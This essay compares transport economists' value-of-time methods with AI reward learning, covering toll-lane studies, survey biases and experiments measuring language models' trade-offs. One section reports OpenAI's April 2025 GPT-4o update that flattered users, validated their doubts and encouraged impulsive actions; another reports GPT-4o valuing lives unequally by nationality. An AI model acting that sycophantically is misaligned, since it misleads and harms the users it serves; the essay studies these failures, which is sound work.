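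Chidambaram and colleagues tested the remedy on simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each made one choice. Their algorithm estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, trains a separate language model for each type using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. When the choices were between pairs, the models predicted the two opposite groups' choices correctly 52% and 55% of the time. Three-way choices raised both figures to 58%, but accuracy for the third group fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true types reached 71% to 77%, so three-way choices closed only a small part of the gap. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra information in any three-way choice rather than from better identification of the types.

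Collecting many varied comparisons from each person would also work, since their choices would then be enough to identify their weights. But each person would have to make at least as many comparisons as the reward model has features, and a realistic model has thousands.

### Segments, distributions and personal rewards

Transport planners mostly divide people into segments. Dekker and colleagues explain that British appraisers use different standard values for different trip purposes. When forecasters model a road charge, they also divide travellers into income groups with different values of time, because a charge affects each group's behaviour differently. Finer segments would describe people better but make the forecasting models slower and more complicated, and planners rarely know travellers' incomes accurately.

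Researchers in both fields also fit distributions. Many economists use the mixed logit model, in which the weights vary between people according to a distribution the analyst chooses. That choice carries the risks Fosgerau found. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) adapts mixed logit to train language models, letting the strength of preferences vary across training examples. This improved an overall measure of alignment by 11.2 points on one small model, Pythia-2.8B. The gains were largest on the datasets where preferences seemed to vary most.

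Another approach is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which. They then tested the model on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its predicted distribution cut this to 13%, because harmful answers tended to have some very low scores, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell by two points. The distribution helped only with this cautious scoring, since scoring by its average gave 32%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that a newer model of this type predicts several peaks more often for answers on which human raters disagree strongly.

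Developers can also try to learn a separate reward for each user, since pooled models predict individual choices poorly. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled choices from a survey spanning 75 countries predicted new participants' choices 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is unclear how much of the error came from differences between people and how much from people choosing inconsistently, for the reason Saravanan and colleagues give.

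*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalised reward models do better. The researchers took 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's wishes and another that deliberately ignored them. Human checkers rated both answers highly for accuracy and relevance, but for meeting the user's wishes, they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

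The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer at most 76% of the time in any subject area. The more telling comparison is between methods that all started from the same smaller model:

| Training method | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 59% | 58% | 61% |
| GPO (personalised) | 59% | 67% | 68% |
| VPL (personalised) | 58% | 67% | 67% |
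| SynthesizeMe (personalised) | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| PAL (personalised) | 49% | 49% | 51% |

Two of the personalised methods beat pooling by six to ten points in two subject areas, but none clearly beat it in the arts. PAL did no better than guessing. The dataset has only one question per user, which put methods that normally learn from several at a disadvantage. The test was also easier than a real choice because the answers that ignored the user's wishes were rated somewhat less helpful in general, so a model could do better than chance without any information about the user.

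### Whose time counts for more

Learning a separate reward for each user is useful when each user can get a different answer. But a city can't build a separate railway for each traveller, so planners must decide how much weight to give each person.

An unweighted average of willingness to pay gives richer travellers more influence. Suppose two travellers dislike an hour's delay equally, but a pound matters half as much to the richer one. Her value of time is then twice as high, and we can't tell from her choices whether that is because she dislikes delay more or because she has more money.

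Dekker and colleagues warn that using each group's own value of time could direct investment towards rail and London and away from buses and the north of England. Standard values reduce this effect, but they can favour the wrong project. Suppose a tram would save the residents of a poor estate ten minutes more than a bus would, but cost them £1.50 more. At a standard value of £10 an hour, the ten minutes are worth £1.67, so the tram looks better. If the residents value an hour at £4, the ten minutes are worth only 67p to them, so they would prefer the bus.

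Economists can instead use people's own values and then give extra weight to benefits for poorer households. The *Green Book* provides such weights, but applying them requires knowing who finally benefits. If a faster train raises rents, for example, some of the gain goes to landlords. Dekker and colleagues know of no transport appraisal that has traced benefits to their final recipients.

A pooled reward model also gives each person a weight, usually one that nobody chose. Raters who complete more comparisons have more influence. Averaging the logit rewards of different types would also treat people unequally, because those who choose consistently would have more influence than those who care just as much but choose less consistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than an average would. That hurts the low-income students,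 but it could protect everyone else from a few people with extreme demands.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose training a single language model to limit the largest loss that any group suffers compared with having its own model. In their test with simulated opinions from four countries, the worst-off group's loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 under ordinary training, and no other group's loss rose. With the simulated personalities, the largest loss fell from 4.14 to 3.44, but another group's loss rose from 1.46 to 1.74. A developer can't determine from the raters' comparisons whether to accept that exchange.

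## Do people choose in surveys as they do in life?

People who answer a travel survey don't have to pay for or take the trips they choose. The traveller can tick a box for the £30 train, but at the station she has to pay the extra £20. Economists who rely on surveys assume that she would make the same choice in both places. If they are wrong, the mistake could be expensive, because time savings are usually the largest benefit in a transport appraisal.

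To check the assumption, researchers need real and hypothetical choices by similar people about the same journey. Two motorways in southern California made this possible in the late 1990s.

### Toll lanes in California

On a ten-mile stretch of State Route 91, near Los Angeles, drivers could stay in the free lanes or pay to use the express lanes. The toll varied by the hour on a published schedule. On Interstate 15, near San Diego, solo drivers could pay to use eight miles of carpool lanes, and the toll changed every six minutes with the traffic. On both roads, a sign showed the toll before drivers chose a lane.

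*Valuing Time and Reliability* (Brownstone and Small, 2004) compares what drivers did on these roads with what they said they would do. Students repeatedly drove the free lanes of State Route 91 and timed themselves to learn how much time the express lanes saved. The survey there gave each respondent up to eight choices between two routes that differed only in toll, travel time and the chance of a delay.

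| Road | People with real choices | People with survey choices | Median value of time, real choices | Median value of time, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Route 91 | 522 | 81 | $20 an hour | $9 an hour |
| Interstate 15 | 266 | 306 | $40 an hour | $16 an hour |

On both roads, the value of time estimated from survey choices was less than half the value estimated from real choices. Only 55 people on State Route 91 supplied both kinds of choice, so part of the gap there could come from differences between the two samples. This is less of a concern for Interstate 15, where most people supplied both in the same telephone interview. Everyone in the Interstate 15 sample had the electronic transponder needed to pay the toll, so they probably valued their time more than most drivers did. That may help explain why both Interstate 15 values are high, but not why they differ.

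The gap on State Route 91 shrank a little in the final analysis. *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability* (Small, Winston and Yan, 2005) estimates median values of time of $21.46 from real choices and $11.92 from the survey. The 90% confidence intervals were wide, at $11 to $29 and $7 to $21 respectively, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Fayyaz, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Stated choices and simulated experiences*, raise a more basic objection. The tolls and times in the survey differed from those drivers faced on the road, so the two sets of choices are not directly comparable. During the morning peak, the express lanes on State Route 91 typically saved only about three minutes. If people value an hour differently when they save it a few minutes at a time, a survey that offers larger savings will produce a different value of time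 even if everyone answers truthfully.

### Late departures and overestimated queues

One of the two explanations Brownstone and Small suggest for the gap is that drivers may plan to use the free lanes but leave home too late. On a normal morning, a driver might pay up to $2 to save ten minutes, so she refuses a $4 toll. When she has overslept and has a meeting at nine, she pays it. If she pictures a normal morning when she answers the survey, her answers will imply a lower value of time than the tolls she pays.

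In that case, both values are right, but for different kinds of mornings. A planner who wants to predict how many people will pay the toll has to count the late mornings too. Brownstone and Small point out that data on unforeseen events, such as childcare emergencies, could be used to test this explanation, but they had none.

Drivers may also misjudge how much time the express lanes save. On both roads, they typically put the saving at about twice its true size. They may have counted delays on parts of the trip that had no express lane, or impatience in heavy traffic may have made the delay feel longer. Suppose a driver values an hour at $12 and the express lanes save her ten minutes, but she believes they save 20. She will pay up to $4. An analyst who knows the true saving divides $4 by ten minutes and gets $24 an hour. In a survey that offers to save her 20 minutes, she will again pay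 up to $4, so the analyst gets $12 an hour, half the value inferred from her real choice, even though her preferences are the same.

Brownstone and Small favour the real-choice value, partly because planners forecast actual minutes. That is a good reason to use it to predict who will pay a toll, but a weaker reason to use it to measure benefits. If misjudgement explains the gap, the driver pays $4 for ten minutes that are worth $2 to her, and an appraisal at $24 an hour counts the $2 she overpays as a benefit.

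They report that Arindam Ghosh partly tested this explanation in his doctoral thesis. He added each commuter's error, the perceived time saving minus the actual one, to a model of choices on Interstate 15. The more commuters overestimated the saving, the more likely they were to use the toll lanes, as the explanation predicts. But adding the error didn't change the value of time inferred from real choices, which suggests that misjudgement had not inflated it. Nobody had tested whether misjudgement affected the survey answers.

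Later evidence also counts against misjudgement. Peer, Knockaert and colleagues (2014), in *Over-reporting vs. overreacting*, asked commuters how long their morning drive took and found that they overstated the actual time by a factor of 1.5 on average. However, neither the commuters' real departure times nor their choices in a hypothetical experiment gave robust evidence that they acted on errors that large. People may exaggerate their travel time when asked but still plan around a fairly accurate sense of it. The study looked at when people travelled, not whether they paid tolls, so it weakens the misjudgement explanation but does not rule it out.

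A survey respondent may also have a motive to mislead. A driver who dislikes tolls may refuse every one in a survey to discourage planners from building toll roads. Researchers in environmental economics have usually worried about the opposite error, that people will promise more for a good cause than they would actually give. Hypothetical choices don't consistently understate or overstate what people would pay.

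### The same choice with and without consequences

Fayyaz and colleagues asked participants to make the same choices between a tolled motorway and a free urban road twice, about two weeks apart. They used an ordinary survey for one session and a driving simulator for the other. In the simulator, participants had to sit through the travel time and pay the toll with real money.

In the simulator, where choices had consequences, participants were more reluctant to take the motorway at all, but they reacted less to the size of the toll. Their responses to travel time and to uncertainty about it did not change significantly. The estimated value of time was higher in the simulator, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. People who began in the simulator chose less consistently in both parts.

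Fayyaz and colleagues cite a similar laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues (2019) that did find a significant gap. The value of time was lower when the choices were hypothetical than when one of the 80 choices, picked at random, had real consequences. But different people took part in the two versions, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

Neither experiment put anyone at risk of being late for work. If late departures caused the gap in California, we would not expect a simulator to reproduce it.

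### Where surveys and real journeys agree

British evidence shows a much smaller gap. Tsoleridis, Choudhury and Hess (2022), in *Deriving transport appraisal values from emerging revealed preference data*, give the details of the GPS study in Yorkshire and the Humber, in which 540 people recorded 12,524 trips. The researchers estimated how time and cost affected the choice between modes such as car, bus and rail, then applied the results to trips from a national travel survey. They compared the resulting values with the official ones from the 2014–15 survey:

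| Trips | Official survey value, per hour | Value from tracked journeys, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting, all distances | £11.69 | £12.90 |
| Business, all distances | £19.01 | £17.13 |
| Other, all distances | £5.34 | £5.40 |
| Commuting, under 20 miles | £8.63 | £11.24 |
| Commuting, 20 to 100 miles | £12.67 | £30.52 |

The overall values are close, but those for longer commutes are far apart. Tsoleridis and colleagues suggest that people may find long journeys hard to imagine in a survey. The simpler explanation is that there were few data on long trips, so the values for them are largely extrapolated. The longest trip in the data behind their model was 61 miles, and only 8% of the trips in the national travel survey were over 20 miles.

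None of the differences between tracked and survey values for particular modes and purposes was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of agreement when the estimates are imprecise. For bus commuters, the survey value was £3.29 an hour and the tracked value was £5.46, with a 95% confidence interval from £3.59 to £7.97, so the true value could be twice the survey value. For car commuters, the survey value was £12.20 and the tracked value was £13.52, with an interval from £9.17 to £19.78. Twice the survey value would be £24.40, well above that interval, so a gap as large as California's is unlikely for British car commuters.

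Results from Sydney were similar. Dekker and colleagues report that Tabasi and colleagues (2023) combined GPS tracking with a survey there. For time spent in a car, real choices gave a somewhat higher value than survey choices did, but the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

The values estimated from real choices depend on assumptions too, although Tsoleridis and colleagues argue that real choices provide "the truth" and that the agreement therefore confirms the survey. They had to decide which options people had, and to estimate the times and costs of the rejected ones using an online service several years after the trips. If a commuter has no usable bus and the analyst assumes that she turned one down, her drive to work will look like evidence that she would pay a lot to save time.

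We can't correct a survey by doubling its values. Tsoleridis and colleagues cite two reviews of many studies that found lower values in surveys than in real choices, but they found almost no gap in their own overall values. The California drivers were choosing whether to pay a toll on a congested road, often on the way to work. Running late and disliking tolls would both matter more in that choice than in one between a car and a train.

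### How the question changes the answer

Even within a survey, people's answers depend on how the researcher describes the choice. The 1994 British survey offered respondents changes to a recent journey in four ways. van de Kaa (2010), in *Sign-dependent Value of Time in Stated Preference*, gives the values of time that later analysts calculated from each kind of question, in euros at 2005 prices:

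| Choice offered | Commuters, per hour | Other non-business travellers, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay more for a faster journey, or keep the usual one | €1.70 | €1.50 |
| A faster journey or a cheaper one | €4.30 | €3.80 |
| A slower journey or a more expensive one | €5.30 | €5.20 |
| Accept a slower journey for less money, or keep the usual one | €13.30 | €12.90 |

Commuters wanted almost eight times as much money to give up an hour as they would pay to gain one. If people judged only the final time and cost, the four values would be about the same.

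Researchers disagree about why the amount people will pay for a gain differs from the amount they will accept for a loss. Mackie and colleagues found that the difference disappeared when their model included a preference for the current journey. They called this preference inertia, and thought that respondents were keeping their usual journey to make the survey easier. The alternative explanation is loss aversion, which would make people demand a lot before accepting any change.

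van de Kaa tested the two accounts on surveys of Dutch drivers from 1988 and 1997. Of 4,035 drivers, 31% kept their usual journey every time a question offered it. If they had only wanted to save effort, many should have skipped the eight other questions or answered them at random. Only seven left all eight blank, and at most about 70 seem to have answered at random. van de Kaa concludes that the asymmetry is a real preference. The test does show that few of these drivers were careless throughout, although a person could still take the easy option when there is one and think harder when there isn't.

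People can also judge real journeys against what they are used to. A commuter used to the coach may see the train fare as a loss, while one used to the train may see the coach's extra two hours as a loss. Two otherwise similar commuters could therefore choose differently at the same fares. Dekker and colleagues cite an argument that the simplest survey questions, which mention only time and cost, may exaggerate these effects. They add that British drivers can rarely pay to arrive sooner, so some may find the question unrealistic.

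Some respondents also answer based on their real circumstances when a survey asks them to imagine different ones. Employers fully reimbursed the travel costs of about half the drivers in the 1997 Dutch survey, but the survey told these drivers to imagine paying themselves. Of these drivers, 19% chose the faster option every time, compared with 14% of all drivers. Differences in income and trip purpose explain part of this gap, but some drivers may have answered as if their employer would still pay. Van de Kaa estimates that this raised the average value of time by a few percent at most.

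The boundary rates on offer can also affect the answers. If every offer in a survey is between £10 and £50 an hour, a respondent who has never put a price on an hour may assume that £30 is normal. This effect is known as anchoring. Van de Kaa describes an example from a survey about saving 50,000 seabirds a year. People who saw no suggested amount were willing to pay $64 on average. When other groups first saw amounts between $5 and $400, their averages ranged from $20 to $143.

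The evidence for anchoring in travel surveys is weaker. Brownstone and Small cite earlier work that found the value of time depended strongly on the range of times and costs in the survey. Dekker and colleagues suggest that different ranges may explain some of the differences between countries and between years. But van de Kaa found no solid evidence of anchoring in the Dutch surveys. The 1988 instructions included an example with a boundary rate of about €3.80 an hour, which should have lowered business travellers' answers most. Their values were lower than those from real journeys, but the difference was within the margin of error.

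A wider range of offers can also raise an estimate without influencing anyone, because it captures high values like those that the Danish survey's offers were too low to measure. To separate this effect from anchoring, researchers would have to assign the ranges at random and compare people's answers to a question that appears in all of them.

### Ratings and usage in AI

A paid rater who compares two chatbot answers is much like a survey respondent, because she usually didn't ask the question, and she won't have to rely on the answer. Users produce evidence closer to revealed preference when they click on a suggestion, edit a draft, or come back the next day. A thumbs-up falls between the two, since the user did ask the question but gives up nothing by pressing the button.

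The California explanations also apply to these signals. A user in a hurry may pick the quick setting every afternoon, although she would tell a researcher that accuracy matters more to her. She may also misjudge how much accuracy she gains by waiting. Suppose she thinks the careful setting is ten percentage points more accurate than the quick one, when the true difference is five. If she waits 20 extra seconds for it, her choice shows that she will wait at least 2 seconds for each point she expects. A developer who uses the true difference will calculate a minimum of 4 seconds. This problem is probably worse for chatbots than for roads, because a driver who pays the toll finds out how long the trip took, but a user may never learn that a confident answer was wrong.

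Behaviour can also reflect impulses that people would prefer not to follow. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an online platform that is designed only to make its users happy but has data only on their behaviour. In the model, users sometimes act on impulse, so they can spend a long time on the platform and get little out of it. Some changes that increase use make them happier and others make them less happy, so usage alone doesn't show whether the platform is helping them.

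In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared survey answers with behaviour on Twitter. They asked users about posts chosen by the site's algorithm, which favoured posts likely to attract clicks and replies, and about posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm's posts contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their views. Because the study was of a social network, we can't infer from it how large the gap between survey answers and behaviour would be for a chatbot.

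### What happened with GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not allow for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's later and longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that training scores each answer with several weighted reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together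 weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model and compared their ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with those of users who had the old one. The users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's own tests, run without users, also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

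The episode is evidence against treating users' reactions as decisive, because the warning came from people whose job was to judge the model. It does not show that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy, because the update also changed other things, including how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI's account did not separate their effects. It also does not show that judgements are more reliable than usage. None of the tests OpenAI relied on for release decisions measured sycophancy, so they missed the problem, and the trial with users might have revealed it if OpenAI had measured whether people were still satisfied weeks later.

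### Using both kinds of choice together

Economists often combine real and survey choices in one model, which they call joint estimation. They use real choices to set the overall level of the value of time, and survey choices to estimate details that real journeys can't reveal. Suppose a survey implies that passengers would pay £8 to save an hour of travel when they have a seat and £12 when they must stand. Real journeys, nearly all of them seated, imply £10. If the survey gets the level wrong but the ratio right, saving an hour of standing is worth £10 × 1.5 = £15.

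To allow for a difference in level, the analyst gives each source its own value of time and its own noise scale. In the notation of the earlier logit model, the log-odds of choosing the faster option are

real choices: s₁(v₁Δt − Δc)

survey choices: s₂(v₂Δt − Δc)

where Δt is the time saved and Δc the extra cost. If nothing links the two lines, combining them adds no information. The gain comes from assuming that some quantity is the same in both, such as the ratio between standing and sitting. If that assumption is false, the survey will distort the result.

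Small and colleagues used this method on State Route 91. They estimated separate average responses to time for real and survey choices, but assumed that unexplained differences between people's responses were equally large in both. They could estimate these differences stably only when they added the survey choices to the real ones. When they left the differences out of the model, adding the survey choices barely changed the results for real choices.

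The simulator experiment somewhat supports using surveys in this way. If consequences change how people respond to money but not to time or uncertainty, a survey can misestimate the value of time and still correctly measure how much people care about reliability compared with speed. The sample was too small to establish this pattern.

Dekker and colleagues consider joint estimation promising for future national studies, with real choices providing the main values and surveys covering matters such as reliability. They note that German and Swiss researchers have already combined the two. Many surveys already ask about a recent trip, so the analyst only needs to add the options the traveller rejected. But iMOVE Australia's *Estimating Simplified Main Tour Mode Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (2026) reports that estimating the times and costs of those options could introduce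 errors, especially for outings with several stops.

The closest counterpart in reward learning is probably *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the robotics paper whose algorithm chooses questions people can easily answer. The algorithm first estimates the reward roughly from demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot what to do, and then refines the estimate with pairwise comparisons. This resembles the way the economists used real choices and survey answers for different purposes, but the algorithm assumes that both sources reflect a single reward. If people demonstrate one trade-off rate and state another, the algorithm will blend the two, whereas Small and colleagues would have estimated each separately.

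OpenAI's weighted reward signals are further from joint estimation, because the company sets the weights by its own judgement instead of estimating any user's trade-off rate.

A developer could copy the economists more closely by using raters' comparisons for the ratio between two features and real choices for the time users will wait. Suppose the developer varies the settings at random, as Lyft varied its prices, and finds from usage logs that users will wait 4 seconds for one more point of accuracy. Suppose raters' comparisons imply that a link to a source is worth as much as three points. If users and raters agree on that ratio, users would wait 12 seconds for the link. But the ratio may be wrong for users because raters don't have to use the sources, and the 4 seconds may not reflect users' considered preferences because they may choose in a hurry or misjudge accuracy. Transport economists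 usually base the level on real choices because they need to predict real journeys. A developer who wants to predict which setting users will pick can do the same, but one who wants the assistant to serve users' considered preferences may have reason to trust their stated rate instead.

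## What trade-offs do language models show when they are given such choices?

An assistant that books trips has to trade its user's money against her time and comfort, even if nobody has told it her trade-off rate. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to find out what rates language models apply, mostly by asking them the kinds of questions economists ask people.

### GPT-4o as a survey respondent

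Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, gave GPT-4o a driver survey that Calfee and colleagues published in 2001. They told the model that it was, for example, a man in his twenties who had finished high school, earned $15 an hour and was making a personal trip. GPT-4o then ranked 13 ways to make the drive, which differed in price, travel time and whether there would be trucks on the road. The researchers collected 60 rankings for each combination of price list, wage, trip purpose, sex, age and education.

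They treated each ranking as a series of 12 choices, in which the language model picked the best of the 13 routes, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on. They then fitted a logit model to these choices to estimate the value of time.

At the original prices, GPT-4o's value of time averaged $7.92 an hour. Calfee and colleagues' estimates for people, adjusted for inflation, range from $6.02 to $10.56. The model's value of time rose slowly with the wage in the prompt, from $6.74 for a driver earning $15 an hour to $8.77 for one earning $50. The income elasticity stayed below 0.3 throughout, so a 10% higher wage raised the value of time by less than 3%. The corresponding increase was about 7% among Fosgerau's Danish drivers.

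Prices mattered far more than wages. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with five more expensive price lists and the same travel times. Their regressions imply these values for a woman in her twenties with a degree, who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business:

| Average boundary rate on offer, per hour | Estimated value of time, per hour |
|---|---|
| $6.60 (original prices) | $8 |
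| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

If GPT-4o applied a fixed value of time and the logit model were correct, every row would show about the same figure. If GPT-4o instead always ranked the routes in the same order, however expensive they were, a fivefold rise in every price would cut the estimated weight on cost to one-fifth and leave the weight on time unchanged. The estimated value of time would then be five times as high. Prices rise fivefold between the $9.70 list and the $48.50 list, and GPT-4o's estimated value of time rose almost fourfold, so it was much closer to repeating a ranking than to applying a fixed rate. A wrong formula for the errors could explain part of the rise, but in Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus's simulations that changed estimates by only about a factor of two.

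Yan and colleagues count the rise as another similarity to people, whose estimates also tend to increase with the rates on offer. But the rise makes $7.92 hard to use as a description of GPT-4o. Suppose a toll road saves the driver in the table ten minutes for $4, a boundary rate of $24 an hour. The estimates from the three lists with the lowest prices predict that GPT-4o, playing this driver, would refuse the toll, and the other three predict that it would pay. The match with the human figures is also limited to the original low prices. On the second list, the estimate for this driver is already slightly above the human range.

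### Hotel rooms for somebody else

In 2026, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, by Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, tested three large models as booking assistants that chose for a person instead of role-playing one. The researchers told each model that a user relied on it for all decisions, and asked it to pick one hotel room from each of 240 pairs. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night and differed in six other features. The researchers fitted a logit model to each language model's choices to estimate how much extra it would pay for each feature. They compared the results with a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues of people's preferences at a Hong Kong hotel.

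| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
| Each floor higher | HK$8 | HK$11 | HK$11 | HK$22 |
| Access to the hotel club | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | HK$325 | HK$304 | HK$165 | HK$226 |
| Smartphone for guests | HK$1,287 | HK$377 | HK$128 | HK$164 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |

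Ten of the 18 estimates are above the human figure. All three models would pay more than people for the club and free cancellation, and less for the view and a higher floor. The human figures come from one hotel, so a difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Two of Llama's estimates are extrapolations, because prices within a pair differed by at most HK$1,600. No pair could directly test whether Llama would pay HK$1,874 for the club.

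The order of the rooms also affected the choices. Llama's coefficients imply that being listed first helped a room as much as a price cut of roughly HK$660 to HK$960. For Gemini, the equivalent was HK$100 to HK$150. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms in every pair, the estimated value of the view for GPT-4o rose from HK$116 to HK$365.

Four smaller models did so badly that the researchers reported no trade-off rates for them. Some picked the first room whatever it offered, as Llama 3.2 3B did every time, and some appeared to prefer higher prices. A logit model can still produce a ratio from such choices, so an analyst has to check the sign of the price weight and the effect of position before interpreting the ratio.

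Descriptions had a large effect even on the bigger models. When the prompt no longer explained that the club included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, the club's estimated value fell by about half for every model. This may be partly reasonable, since a club that might not serve breakfast is worth less. Adding two sentences about sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled the view's estimated value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models, which is harder to defend. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions.

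### What the model knows about the user

Reusens and colleagues also gave the models information about the user. In one version, the user was on a business trip, and the employer was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable. The estimate for club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. In another, the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible. Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two did so in more than 95% of pairs.

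The estimates were higher when an employer was paying, as they should be for an assistant. But HK$92,562 is 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Gemini's choices hardly depended on price in this version, and dividing by a price weight close to zero gives a very large ratio. With the student, Gemini behaved like survey respondents who always take the cheaper option, so its choices give only upper limits on what it would pay.

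Past choices had similar effects. After three examples in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the estimate for the club rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Three examples of cheap choices generally lowered the estimates. A single clear example of a cheap choice lowered all of Llama's and Gemini's estimates, but raised GPT-4o's for every feature except the minibar. When the researchers combined the business traveller with three examples of expensive choices, Gemini seemed to treat a high price as an advantage in itself.

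These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off rate, but a good assistant wouldn't have one. Rewording the question without changing the user or the rooms is a fairer test of consistency. In that test, Gemini's estimates varied little, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied most, with some turning negative. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in a February 2026 version, is the newest of the three. Its steadiness may be a sign of progress, although three models from three companies can't establish a trend.

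### The price of an hour's wait

The hotel pairs mixed seven features, whereas Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) tested one inconvenience at a time in *Cash or Comfort?*. In their main example, a user has arrived for an appointment and can get part of the price back by waiting. The model, as the user's assistant, accepts or declines. The researchers varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and defined the price of the wait as the refund at which the model agrees to wait half the time. They took this definition from Keeling and colleagues (2024), whose experiment in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* had models trade points against pain or pleasure that existed only in the prompt.

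The table shows the price of a 60-minute wait for six models, all released by early 2025. The second column gives the prices for the standard question, and each column after it gives the prices when the researchers changed one thing.

| Model | Standard question | User asks in the first person | Model reasons before answering | Question in French | Question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | under €0.10 | €0.37 | €0.70 |
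| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 | €6.14 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.51 | €3.95 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 | €7.40 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 | €90.32 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 | €16.34 | €5.94 |

On the standard question, the highest price is 55 times the lowest. A user who switched assistants could get very different decisions even though her own preferences had not changed. Llama looks the most stable in the first three columns of prices, but in Chinese it refused every refund offered for the hour. Cedro and colleagues considered whether the models were inferring the local cost of living from the language, but found that the pattern did not clearly support this.

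Some choices don't fit any trade-off between money and waiting. Llama and Gemini accepted about €1 for waits of up to five hours. In at least one scenario, every model undervalued or turned down free offers, such as €1,000 for no wait. DeepSeek was more likely to decline round sums such as €10 or €100 than the amounts next to them. When the researchers asked about the free offers, the models often replied that they were suspicious. It is reasonable to be suspicious of a stranger offering €1,000, but this means the models were judging something the researchers had not listed as an attribute. Asking the models to reason first greatly reduced this problem, and eliminated it for DeepSeek and GPT-4o.

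### From choices to exchange rates

In these experiments, the user bears the loss. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., February 2025) instead asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The options ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting Earth, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers used these answers to calculate trade-off rates, meaning how many units of one outcome a model would exchange for another.

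The first step gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ, the cumulative normal curve, does the job of the logistic curve in the logit model. Each outcome has its own noise. The researchers fit these numbers to many comparisons, asking about each pair in both orders.

The second step deals with quantities. To compare lives saved in different countries, the researchers estimate a utility for each number of lives N and fit a curve through these utilities, separately for each country:

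U(N) = a ln N + b.

Two outcomes have equal value where their curves give the same utility. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, setting a ln N₁ + b₁ equal to a ln N₂ + b₂ gives

N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a).

The researchers found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

Under this formula, a modest preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose a model picks Japan over the United States in 76% of comparisons between equal numbers of lives. If the combined noise √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) is 1, the gap b₂ − b₁ is about 0.7. With a slope of 1, the exchange rate is exp(0.7), or about two American lives for one Japanese life. With a slope of 0.3, the rate is about ten to one. The model favours Japan equally often in both cases when the numbers of lives are equal, but in the second it responds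 less to changes in those numbers. A rate of ten to one may therefore come partly from a weak response to quantity rather than a strong preference between nationalities.

The wording allows another explanation, because news that people were saved also implies that they were in danger, which may be more surprising in one country than in another. A model could therefore prefer one piece of news without being willing to sacrifice anyone in the other country.

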